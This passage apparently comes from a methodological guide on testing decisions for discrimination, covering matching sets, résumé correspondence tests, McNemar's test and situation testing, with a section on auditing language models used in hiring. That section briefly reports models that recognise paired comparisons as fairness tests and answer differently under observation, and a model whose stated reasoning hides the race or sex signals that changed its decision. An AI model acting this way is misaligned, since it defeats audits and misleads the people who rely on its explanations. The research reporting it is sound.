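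They also built an artificial set of ten million stops in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. Controlling for all the recorded features gave roughly equal frisk rates, which correctly indicated no direct discrimination but did not reveal the indirect kind. The simulated officers still frisked Black and Hispanic people at 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds for white people who were equally likely to be armed, because the officers relied on features with little bearing on whether someone had a weapon.

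A test for indirect discrimination should therefore match people only on features that the decision-maker can justify using. Even a test for direct discrimination can go wrong if it matches on many features. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Jung and colleagues point out that a test which controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination, although the lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

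### What to ask about each feature

A feature is a candidate for the matching set if it serves the purpose of the decision, so the same feature may qualify for one decision and not for another. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, use postcodes as an example. An insurer covering homes against floods can justify using postcodes because they carry information about terrain and past flooding, but a university choosing students cannot, because where applicants live has no bearing on their merit.

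People may also disagree about how much the purpose matters. American rules for allocating donated kidneys once gave priority to patients whose antigens, the markers the immune system uses to recognise tissue, matched the donor's. White patients found matches more often, partly because relatively few donors were Black. Ayres argued that drugs that suppress the immune system had made matching less important, and that Black patients' claims outweighed the remaining benefit. He therefore proposed leaving antigen matching out of the controls.

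Bornholz and Heckman (2004), in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, objected that this measures mere disparity. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court condemned only practices that lacked a business necessity, and a good match does keep a transplanted kidney working longer. This is a good objection to any test that drops a feature just because it explains a gap. But Bornholz and Heckman also recognise that profit sets the standard of necessity for an employer and not for a transplant system, and they suggest counting days of pain-free or useful life instead. Medical evidence can settle how much a match prolongs a kidney's life, but someone must still judge how large that benefit must be to justify giving fewer kidneys to Black patients.

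British courts treat a feature that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic as if it were that characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson give the examples of pregnancy and of a state retirement age that differed between men and women. If a tester required a match on pregnancy, no man could be a comparator for a pregnant woman. Most features correspond less closely, and correlation alone is a poor reason to exclude them, since nearly everything about a person is somewhat correlated with sex or race. A test of lending should not match on hair length, because it is related to sex and has no plausible effect on repayment. It is harder to decide whether to match on postcode, which is related both to race and to the value of the house that secures the loan.

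For such cases Ayres proposed a compromise: keep the feature but cap how much it may explain. Hutchins, in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, reports Ayres's example of car loans made without full paperwork. These loans cost the lender more, so the tester asks financial experts for a generous estimate of the extra cost and lets missing paperwork explain price differences up to that amount. In Ayres's data, the uncapped effect of missing paperwork was more than three times a reasonable estimate of the extra cost.

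In the invented example, suppose the bank's repayment records justified a 20-point advantage for long tenure instead of 50. Tenure would then explain 30% of 20 points, or 6 points of the overall gap, and leave 9 unexplained. Jung and colleagues object that caps are hard to set and defend in practice. They are right, but a tester who includes a feature without a cap, or leaves it out, has also decided how much it may explain and has to defend that decision too.

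Earlier discrimination may have produced a characteristic used for matching. Women may earn less because employers underpaid them, and people may have thin credit records because lenders turned them down in the past. A characteristic can also be measured less accurately for one group. The legal scholar Talia Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess, who study credit pricing by algorithm, note that credit agencies may give less weight to borrowing from finance companies than to borrowing from banks. If minority borrowers use finance companies more, two people with the same score may not be equally likely to repay. The laboratory tests for antigens had a similar flaw. Researchers had developed them mainly in white populations, and Bornholz and Heckman acknowledge that the tests worked less well for African Americans.

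A characteristic affected by past discrimination can still be a valid one to match on. For example, a low income makes a loan harder to repay even if discrimination caused the low income. Matching applicants on income is reasonable when asking what a particular lender did wrong, but leaving income out is reasonable when asking how much labour market disadvantage the lender passes on.

The most suspect features are those that the decision-maker assigned. An employer that puts women in low grades and then pays strictly by grade will show no pay gap among people in the same grade. Likewise, "furtive movements" was the officers' description of the people they had stopped, so a test that matches on it treats the officers' perceptions as a justification for their decisions.

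Ayres found a less obvious case in traffic stops by the Los Angeles police. The department's analysts had controlled for each officer's age, sex, complaints and commendations. According to Hutchins, they found that officers were 51% more likely to ask to search Black drivers than white drivers, and 4% more likely to ask to search Hispanic drivers. When Ayres removed the controls for officers, the figures rose to 76% and 16%. Those controls make sense for testing whether similar officers treat drivers of different races differently. But an officer's record of complaints does not make a driver a better candidate for a search, and the department decides which officers patrol which streets. In a measure of the whole department, the controls therefore hide the part of the disparity that comes from those assignments.

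These considerations conflict for time in the current job. Tenure is plausibly related to repayment, although the bank ought to show this from its own records. It is a weak proxy for sex, since 80 of the women have long tenure and 60 of the men have short tenure. Employers and family circumstances mostly determined it, and the bank influenced it only by deciding how to count parental leave. The main doubt is that some women may have short tenure because an employer dismissed them for being pregnant. Matching on tenure seems defensible in a test for direct discrimination. In a test for indirect discrimination, tenure is the requirement being challenged, so the test should either not match on it or let it explain only as much of the disparity as the repayment records support.

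### Explainable discrimination

Several researchers have tried to replace some of this judgment with a rule. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, split the overall gap into a part that a chosen feature explains and a "bad" remainder:

$$D_{\text{all}} = D_{\text{expl}} + D_{\text{bad}}$$

$$D_{\text{expl}} = \sum_i P^*(+ \mid e_i)\,\big[P(e_i \mid \text{man}) - P(e_i \mid \text{woman})\big]$$

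Here $e_i$ is a value of the explanatory feature, such as a degree programme, and $P^*(+ \mid e_i)$ is the acceptance rate the programme would have had without discrimination. The estimate of this rate is the simple average of the men's and women's rates.

In their worked example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a fictitious university.

| Programme | Women accepted | Men accepted | Estimated fair rate |
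|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 120 of 800 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 20% |
| Computer science | 70 of 200 (35%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 40% |
| Both | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | |

The overall gap is 22 points. At the fair rates the university would have accepted 24% of the women and 36% of the men, so the choice of programme explains 12 points and the other 10 are bad discrimination.

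Treating each programme's actual acceptance rate as the fair one, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, understates the discrimination. Most applicants to medicine are women, so the bias against women lowers its actual rate and makes the programme look more selective than it is. With those rates, the explained part rises to 15.6 points and the bad part falls to 6.4, because some of the discrimination is counted as medicine's selectivity.

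Žliobaitė and colleagues base the simple average on two assumptions. The first is that the decision-maker scores everyone's qualifications objectively, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women, so the bias changes the result only for people near the threshold. The second is that women and men within a programme are equally capable, so about as many men gain from the bias as women lose, and the fair rate lies halfway between the two groups' rates.

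Two further assumptions matter more for the choice of a matching set. The law or an expert must name the explanatory feature in advance, and all the bad discrimination in the past data must be direct. If the bank's tester names tenure, the formula gives an explainable part of 15 points and a bad part of zero. That result is worthless for judging a complaint that the tenure requirement is itself discriminatory, because the second assumption excludes indirect discrimination. The method measures well how much of a gap an accepted explanation covers, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept the explanation.

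Matching people on several features at once soon leaves very few in each group. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders therefore sorted people into clusters with similar features and treated each cluster as one value of the explanatory feature in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013). *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes another method, which predicts each person's protected characteristic from their other features and compares people whose predictions fall in the same range. Both methods make it practical to match on many features, but this also makes it easier to include features that should be left out.

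### Conditional estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson take their rule from UK law. They start from a common measure called conditional statistical parity, which requires a model's average prediction to be the same for each protected group once people match on the legitimate features. In effect it requires a conditional gap of zero, with predictions in place of approvals. They think the law is also concerned with whether the predictions are right, so they define a model's error for person *i* as

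$$\epsilon_i = \hat p(y_i \mid x_i) - p(y_i \mid x_i^{\text{true}})$$

This is the estimated probability of an outcome, such as default, minus the true one. Conditional estimation parity requires the average error to be the same across protected groups among people with the same legitimate features $x_l$:

$$E[\epsilon \mid x_l, x_p] = E[\epsilon \mid x_l]$$

where $x_p$ is the protected characteristic. Suppose a model gives a group of matched women and men the same 20% risk of default, when the true risk is 20% for the men and 10% for the women. The conditional gap in predictions is zero, but the model overstates the women's risk by ten points and fails the new test. A model that predicts different risks for the young and the old can pass it if the difference is real. When the true risks of the matched groups are equal, the two tests come to the same thing.

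Sargeant and Magnusson decide which features are legitimate by considering whether a feature would belong in a true model of the outcome and whether the law permits its use. They illustrate this with the Finnish credit-scoring decision against Svea Ekonomi.

| Feature | Legitimate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, assets, type of employment | Yes | They bear on the applicant's own ability to repay |
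| Age | Not in this case | It might be for young people with little credit history |
| Place of residence | No | The lender had no evidence that it showed an individual's ability to repay |
| First language | No | It separates applicants along ethnic lines |
| Sex | No | EU law forbids its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |

The tribunal accepted employment as a factor, which gives some support to a lender that counts time in the job. The table also shows that the approach is weakest in its treatment of sex. Sargeant and Magnusson read the tribunal as holding that sex should not be part of the true model, which treats a rule about what lenders may do as a claim about who repays. Sex might well help to predict default even if the law bans lenders from using it.

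Another difficulty is that nobody observes the true probability. For the Finnish case, the paper infers it from the tribunal's view that Finnish and Swedish speakers do not legitimately differ in creditworthiness, and then counts the difference in their scores as error. The paper accepts that this error is hard to measure directly. A tester can calculate a conditional gap from the bank's decisions alone, but estimating the error also requires knowing who would have repaid, including the people the bank refused. The paper's main advance is to distinguish a difference in risk from a mistake about risk, since a lender can sometimes defend the first but has a much weaker case for the second.

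### Why the algorithm's inputs cannot supply the list

A regulator might try to avoid the problem by controlling which features an algorithm may use. Gillis and Spiess tested this in a simulation based on Boston mortgage applications from 1990. The data did not record who defaulted, so they simulated the defaults and assumed that race had no direct effect on them. They trained a model on 2,000 borrowers, with about 50 features for each, and used it to predict default for another 2,000.

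Removing race from the inputs left most of the difference in predicted risk among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Also removing the ten features most strongly correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, because the remaining features together still carried much of the same information. The defaults were simulated, so the results show what can happen but do not estimate disparities in real lending.

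Another possible shortcut is to match on whichever features the algorithm uses. Gillis and Spiess trained a second type of model, which selects its own features, on ten random samples from the same population. The selected features varied considerably from sample to sample, although the predictions for each racial group were similar in the runs they compared. A matching set copied from such a model would depend partly on which random sample the model was trained on.

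Gillis and Spiess point out that the longer the list of features that make people "similarly situated", the less likely a test is to find a disparity. If the list includes everything that helps to predict default, an algorithm that sets prices by predicted default by definition never treats similar people differently. They found little guidance in court decisions or regulations on what to include, and they argue that lawmakers and regulators should decide this as a question of values.

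Their illustration treats borrowers as similarly situated if they have the same income, credit score and job tenure. The invented bank would pass under that list. A regulator who removed job tenure from the list would see whatever part of the 15-point gap income and credit score could not explain.

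## Changing only the protected characteristic in a test profile

Once a tester has decided which features must match, the most direct way to get a comparator is to write one. The tester copies a profile, changes only the protected characteristic and submits both versions, so nobody has to find a real man who resembles Anna. Economists call this a correspondence test when the profiles are job applications. It has four steps:

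1. Write a base profile, such as a résumé that suits a particular job.
2. Copy it and change only the signal of race or sex, usually the name.
3. Submit both versions to the same decision-maker under the same conditions.
4. Repeat this with many profiles and count the pairs in which only one version succeeds.

The copied profile matches the original on everything except the protected characteristic, so this method can test only for direct discrimination.

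### The résumé study in Boston and Chicago

Researchers first ran such tests by sending pairs of trained testers, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. They matched the testers in each pair on height, age, dialect and style of dress. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) lists the weaknesses of this method. Training cannot remove every difference between two people, the testers know what the study is looking for, and the cost limits a study to a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can distort the result.

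Bertrand and Mullainathan used written résumés instead. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer service jobs with 4,870 fictitious résumés adapted from real ones. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random carried a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. An employer would probably notice two identical résumés, so the four differed. Random assignment replaced exact copying by making each name as likely, across the whole study, to appear on a good résumé as on a poor one.

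Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Eight extra years of experience would raise the callback rate by about the same 3.2 percentage points. Employers favoured the White names in 8.4% of advertisements and the Black names in 3.5%. They treated the two groups equally in the other 88%, nearly always by calling nobody. The study measured invitations to interview, not job offers or pay.

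### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose a tester submits 500 pairs of résumés to a hiring tool. The résumés in each pair are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's.

| | Woman advances | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Man advances** | 180 | 40 |
| **Man rejected** | 22 | 258 |

The tool advances 220 men (44%) and 202 women (40.4%), a gap of 3.6 points. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the tester needs only the 62 pairs with different outcomes. If sex made no difference, each of these would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test compares the two counts, *b* = 40 and *c* = 22:

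$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{18^2}{62} \approx 5.2$$

A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). To correct for small counts, some testers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives a statistic of 4.7 and a p-value of about 0.03.

The statistic does not measure the size of the gap. If the same 62 pairs had occurred among 5,000, p would be unchanged but the gap would be only 0.36 points. Changing the name altered the decision in 12% of pairs, a rate that cannot be read from the gap either. Some of those changes may have come from the particular names rather than from sex. A tester can check by running placebo pairs, in which both copies carry men's names, and seeing how often the decision still changes.

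### Language models that read résumés

Employers increasingly screen applicants with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A tester can run thousands of pairs through such a model without waiting for employers to call back. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan took 6,006 real American job postings and created four Black-White pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 in all. Within a pair, the candidates had the same education, work history, age and sex. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They ran this test on fourteen models, and also tested thirteen of them on 48,048 male-female pairs.

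The table gives the results for six of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model and release date | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
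| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The race gaps for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini are too small to distinguish from zero, as is GPT-5.4-mini's sex gap. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White or male names. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

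The gap alone is a poor summary of a model's results. GPT-oss-120b's race gap is close to zero, but its answer changed with the name in 2,803 pairs (12%), twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in nearly a million résumé summaries that four models wrote with only the names changed. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied in the most extreme cases. This made decisions in a simulated hiring process less stable in both directions, which an audit that measures only the gap could miss.

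Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten openly available models choose between two candidates for each job. They changed the race, sex and age signals of one candidate, kept the other candidate the same, and listed each candidate first in half of the trials. Each version of a model made 121,600 decisions. The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger candidates. Age had the largest effect, with older candidates losing 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points depending on the model.

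Other audits have produced conflicting results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large 2025 experiment in which models gave higher scores to female names but lower ones to Black men's names. It also cites two studies from India. In one, models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. The other changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

### How the set-up changes the result

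Part of the disagreement comes from what the prompt contains besides the résumé. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) first repeated simple name-swap tests with an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no gap. It then kept the instruction and added a company's name, location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

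Comparing pairs exposed a problem that the models' stated reasons did not. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the race or sex signal, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested this method by sending 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of its 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When asked to rank otherwise identical applications under different names, the models ranked them as tied every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the models were asked what such a request was for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A side-by-side comparison of identical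 applications therefore reveals very little about how a model treats real applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by hiding the comparison. They assigned names to applications of different quality so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and no single request looked like a test. Unprompted, the models described the requests as fairness tests only 2% of the time. The advantage of being listed first was still about twice the size of the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. To test their method, they also added artificial disparities to the rankings. The method detected the large ones but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero.

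With the reworded instructions, the racial gap was 0.01 when the Black and White names were on the same applications. It had first appeared to be 0.32, until the researchers noticed that the names in that part of the data had been on different applications.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.5-397B, the one model in both studies, advanced Black-named candidates about one point more often. The five models of Vohra and Ravikiran together shortlisted them 0.2 points less often, with a margin of error that includes zero. The difference may come from the other four models or from the materials, since Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 base profiles for hiring. In either case, a result for one prompt is weak evidence about another, so a tester should use the employer's own prompt and format.

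### Two tests of applicant tracking systems

Employers use applicant tracking systems to store, sort and rank applications. Two papers from August 2026 propose ways to test these systems, and both demonstrate their methods on systems the researchers built themselves.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had language models write 100 candidate profiles for each of five jobs, then nine altered versions of each profile. A program ranked the profiles by how closely their text resembled the job description. Depending on the version, between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten.

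The design usefully includes unqualified candidates, because a tool that raised every score for one group would pass a test that looked only for qualified people losing their places. But the altered profiles change several things at once. One turns the candidate into an older woman who lives far from the job and speaks English as well as French, and English is a qualification for many jobs. The team checks for accidental changes in qualifications by comparing similarity scores before and after, but the test is supposed to audit those same scores, so the check couldn't distinguish bias from a real change in qualifications.

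A more basic problem with the shortlist figures is that the program ranks each altered version only against other candidates altered in the same way. Every list has ten places, so if four people drop out, four others must enter. This means *b* always equals *c*, and McNemar's test can never find a difference. If the program had taken the same number of points from every woman, nobody's rank would have changed.

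In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained a scoring model on existing US census records, with sex, race and age among its inputs, and treated a predicted income above 50,000 dollars as selection for a job. He then reset those three inputs in each person's record and scored everyone again. The decision changed in 8.0% of cases. Only 0.9% were rejections that became selections, which is surprising if the reset moved everyone into the favoured group, as Barach describes.

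Barach's most useful result is that a gap remained after he reversed every decision that the reset had changed. Women's selection rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%, but US regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign. The remaining gap came through inputs that he had classed as merit, such as education and weekly hours.

### Why a tool that ignores sex passes

Barach's reset has no effect on a model that does not use the protected characteristics or their listed proxies. In symbols, if the decision is some function *g* of the features alone, then

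$$\delta = g(x) - g(x) = 0$$

for every pair. Anna's bank would therefore get through five hundred such pairs without a single difference, despite its 15-point gap in approvals. The test would show only that the formula does not use sex, which anyone could have learned by reading it.

Leaving out the field that states race does not ensure that a language model ignores race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a line about belonging to a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies in which models made racist decisions on the basis of dialect alone, and in which the prose in résumés without names still revealed the writer's identity. If an employer deletes names before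 the model sees a résumé, a name-swap test will always find no difference, even if the model favours candidates from certain colleges, so the tester has to vary the remaining signals instead.

A college is a less clean signal of race than a name because colleges also differ in prestige and location, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. Using separate examples, they identified the pattern of activity inside the models associated with race. When they neutralized it, the preference for the Black colleges shrank, which is their best evidence that race played a part.

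### What else a name conveys

Names can also signal more than race. An employer who rejects Lakisha may be reacting to the social class that the name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this against birth records and found little relationship between the education of mothers who chose a name and the callbacks it received. They also found that an address in a better neighbourhood helped Black names no more than White ones, whereas it would be expected to help Black names more if employers were mainly worried about class. Bone and colleagues used a list of about 500 names for each combination of race and sex, so that the associations of any one name would matter little. Neither approach covers the many Black Americans whose names do not signal race.

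Names can also suggest age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names given to babies born between 1974 and 1979, who were in their twenties when the study ran. Gao and colleagues drew partly on the same list for entry-level jobs in 2026, when people born in those years were around 50. Their profiles stated an age, which should help. But if the names used for one race sound older than those used for the other, some of the measured race gap could be an age gap, and Bone and colleagues found that age had the larger effect. A tester can reduce this risk by choosing names given in the birth years the résumés imply.

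A copied profile may also match almost no real person. If a tester puts a man's name on the résumé of a woman who attended a women's college and captained its rugby team, the result may confuse a human reader and be unlike the résumés the software usually processes. The tester could remove such details first, but the test would then cover only people whose résumés don't otherwise indicate their sex. Starting from real careers, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, helps. There is a larger dispute about whether it makes sense at all to change someone's race and hold the rest of their life fixed.

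### Heckman's objection

In *Detecting Discrimination*, the economist James Heckman (1998) made the best-known statistical criticism of paired tests. He argued that they rest on an unverified assumption that the traits employers act on but testers do not see are distributed the same way in both groups. If they are not, a test can find discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists.

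An invented case shows how, even if the unseen traits are equal on average. An employer hires everyone whose ability is at least 60. Ability is the score visible on the résumé plus an unseen part that the employer discovers at interview. The unseen part averages zero for both sexes, but its standard deviation *σ*, a measure of spread, is 10 for men and 5 for women. If it follows a bell curve, the chance of being hired with a résumé score of *x* is

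$$P(\text{hired}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-60}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

| Résumé score | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 2% |
| 70 | 84% | 98% |

The employer applies the same rule to everyone, but a tester who sends weak résumés finds a large gap against women. Candidates with weak résumés need exceptional qualifications that the résumé doesn't show, and more men than women have them. A tester who sends strong résumés finds a gap against men. If the employer instead discriminates by taking 5 points off every woman's score, the hiring rate for women with a résumé score of 70 falls to 84%, the same as men's, and the test detects no discrimination.

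In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2010), the economist David Neumark proposed sending résumés of varying quality as a remedy. The spread of the unseen traits determines how steeply the hiring rate rises with the résumé score, so a tester who measures the rise in each group can estimate the difference in spread and correct for it. In the example, both sexes reach a hiring rate of 50% at a score of 60 if the employer is fair, but women reach it only at 65 if the employer deducts the 5 points. The method assumes that a qualification is worth the same for both groups, which is a weaker assumption than equal spread.

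Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés of two qualities. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. By Neumark's reasoning, the larger rise for White names suggests that unobserved qualities vary less among White applicants, which would lower their callback rate when employers call so few people. Heckman's objection therefore gives little reason to think that the 3.2-point gap overstates discrimination. The gap may understate it, although the rise for Black names was too small to measure well.

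How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who has only a résumé can only guess at the unseen traits from the applicant's group. Rejecting a woman because women are thought to vary less still treats her differently because of her sex, and the Finnish tribunal refused to accept group statistics as an excuse for that. The objection is serious for an economist who wants to separate prejudice from guesswork, but much less serious for a tester who asks whether changing the name changes the decision, particularly with software, where the tester can control every input.

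Heckman also objected that these tests measure discrimination at the average firm. Workers can avoid firms that discriminate, so the discrimination they face depends on where they end up applying. This objection is weaker if many employers use similar models. Bone and colleagues found that 14.5% of younger candidates and 20.1% of older ones had less than an even chance against their rival with at least nine of the ten models. These candidates would have gained little by applying elsewhere.

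## Finding similar people in the decision records

Testers often can't swap names because they have no access to the decision-maker. The loan officers may have made their decisions years ago, or the company may not let outsiders run its software. The tester then has only a file of past applicants, with their features and the decisions they received, and has to look for comparators among these real people. Few of them will match a complainant exactly, so the tester needs a formula to decide who is close enough.

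The usual method is situation testing, which originally meant tests with matched pairs of people. In 2011, Thanh, Ruggieri and Turini adapted the idea into a search through records.

### The algorithm

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, set out the method in a form that a tester can follow directly. For a woman whose loan application the bank refused, the steps are:

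1. Choose a distance function that uses the features in the matching set and ignores both sex and the decision.
2. Find the *k* women and the *k* men nearest to her, leaving her out.
3. Calculate the share of each group that the bank refused, $p_w$ for the women and $p_m$ for the men, and subtract: $\Delta p = p_w - p_m$.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound for $\Delta p$, and flag the case if the bound is above the largest gap the tester will accept, which is usually zero.

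The usual distance is the average of the differences on each of the *m* features:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j(x_j, x'_j)$$

For a number such as income, $d_j$ is the difference between the two people divided by the range in the whole file:

$$d_j = \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\max_j - \min_j}$$

For a categorical feature such as type of housing, $d_j$ is 0 if the two people are in the same category and 1 otherwise. The overall distance, called Gower's distance, runs from 0 to 1.

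Suppose the incomes of the invented bank's 400 applicants range from 20,000 to 80,000 and their time in their current job from 0 to 20 years. Carl has the same income as Anna and four more years in his job, so his distance from her is (0 + 4/20)/2 = 0.1. Another man, Dan, has been in his job for four years, as Anna has, and earns 44,000 to her 38,000, so his distance is (6,000/60,000 + 0)/2 = 0.05, half of Carl's. Adding one applicant with an income of 620,000 cuts Dan's distance to 0.005 and leaves Carl's at 0.1, although nothing about Anna, Dan or Carl has changed.

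Giving every feature equal weight is still a choice, and it has odd consequences. If the file records whether people rent or own their homes, a tenant and an owner count as differing as much on that feature as the poorest and richest applicants do on income. A tester who uses this distance should at least check which differences it treats as equal.

### How many neighbours

The confidence bound shows how much of a gap could be due to chance:

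$$L = \Delta p - z\sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w) + p_m(1-p_m)}{k}}$$

For a one-sided 95% bound, *z* is 1.645. Suppose the bank refused 70% of the similar women and 50% of the similar men.

| Neighbours in each group (*k*) | Women refused | Men refused | Gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| 30 | 21 | 15 | 0.20 | −0.004 |
| 100 | 70 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

With ten neighbours in each group, the gap amounts to two decisions, which is too small to establish discrimination. A bound of −0.15 is compatible with a bank that refuses similar men more often than women. With a hundred in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that 30 is a common size for situation tests without software, but in this example 30 is slightly too few to make chance an unlikely explanation.

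The formula works badly in small groups with extreme results. If the bank refused all ten women and none of the ten men, the square root is zero and the bound is 1, which allows for no uncertainty despite resting on only twenty decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to exact methods for small samples. The bound also applies to one complainant at a time, so a tester who runs the calculation for all 110 women the bank refused should expect to flag five or six of them even if the bank had decided every application at random.

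### A gap that comes from the matching

The bound deals only with chance. It assumes that the two groups of neighbours are otherwise alike, and they may not be.

A fixed rule that ignores sex gives the same decision to every neighbour who matches the complainant exactly, just as it does to copied profiles. Any gap that situation testing finds under such a rule must come from differences between the neighbours.

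Alvarez and Ruggieri's synthetic loan data show how this happens. They simulated 5,000 applicants, about a third of them women, and a bank whose software approves a loan if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} > 225{,}000$$

The rule has no term for sex. The simulated women do have lower salaries and bank balances, because the researchers built a penalty for women into both. With 15 neighbours in each group, situation testing flagged 55 of the 1,712 women, and in 44 of those cases the lower bound was above zero. The average neighbours in the 55 cases were these:

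| | Nearest women | Nearest men |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 94,372 | 96,182 |
| Balance | 26,093 | 26,347 |
| Salary plus five times balance | 224,837 | 227,919 |
| Share refused | 59% | 15% |

The men's salaries are only 2% higher than the women's and their balances 1% higher, which would make them good matches by most standards. But the women's average total is 163 below the cut-off and the men's is 2,919 above it, and that small difference goes with a 44-point gap in refusals.

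The mismatch favours men for a reason that would also apply to real data. Under the study's equations, the average total is about 250,000 for men and 206,500 for women. Around the cut-off, therefore, women become rarer and men more common as totals rise. A woman with a total near 225,000 will tend to have more women just below her than just above, with the reverse true for men, so her nearest neighbours of each sex lean towards the average for that sex.

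The way the simulation sets salaries also makes exact matching almost impossible. Every man's salary is a multiple of 10,000, while each woman's is a multiple of 10,000 minus a random multiple of 1,500. Only about two women in a thousand could have exactly the same salary as a man.

Larger groups make the problem worse. The number of women flagged rose from 55 with 15 neighbours to 107 with 100 and 204 with 250. A larger *k* reduces the role of chance, but it also brings in people less similar to the complainant. In the earlier example, going from 10 neighbours to 100 would be a pure gain only if the extra 90 were as similar to the complainant as the first 10.

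All 55 cases are false positives for direct discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri were mainly interested in indirect discrimination, which they built into the data, and their own method, counterfactual situation testing, uses an adjusted version of the complainant's profile to find similar men. But ordinary situation testing is a poor measure of indirect discrimination too. It flags women near the cut-off but misses a woman with a total of 180,000, even though the same penalty reduced her salary.

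### Checks on a reported gap

If the tester can run the software, the simplest check is to resubmit the complainant's record with only the sex changed, which requires no neighbours. If the tester knows the formula but cannot run the software, they can calculate every neighbour's total to see whether the two groups fall on different sides of a cut-off.

With neither, the tester should first print the average features of the two groups side by side, as in the table above, then set a maximum distance and repeat the test with smaller values each time. If the gap fades as the matches improve, the mismatch probably caused it, but a gap that persists suggests that the decisions depended on sex or on something the decision-maker knew that is not in the file.

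A strict maximum distance leaves some complainants with too few neighbours, or none. This violates the overlap condition, which requires both groups to contain people with comparable features. The tester should report how many complainants are excluded for this reason, because their circumstances are often the ones that differ most between the sexes.

Another check is to run the same test on data known to contain no direct discrimination. Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, made such data from census, parole and jail records. They predicted each person's chance of a good outcome from every feature except race, then generated new outcomes from those predictions. If situation testing flags 55 women in the real file and 50 in a file generated this way, the bank's treatment of women explains very little of the result.

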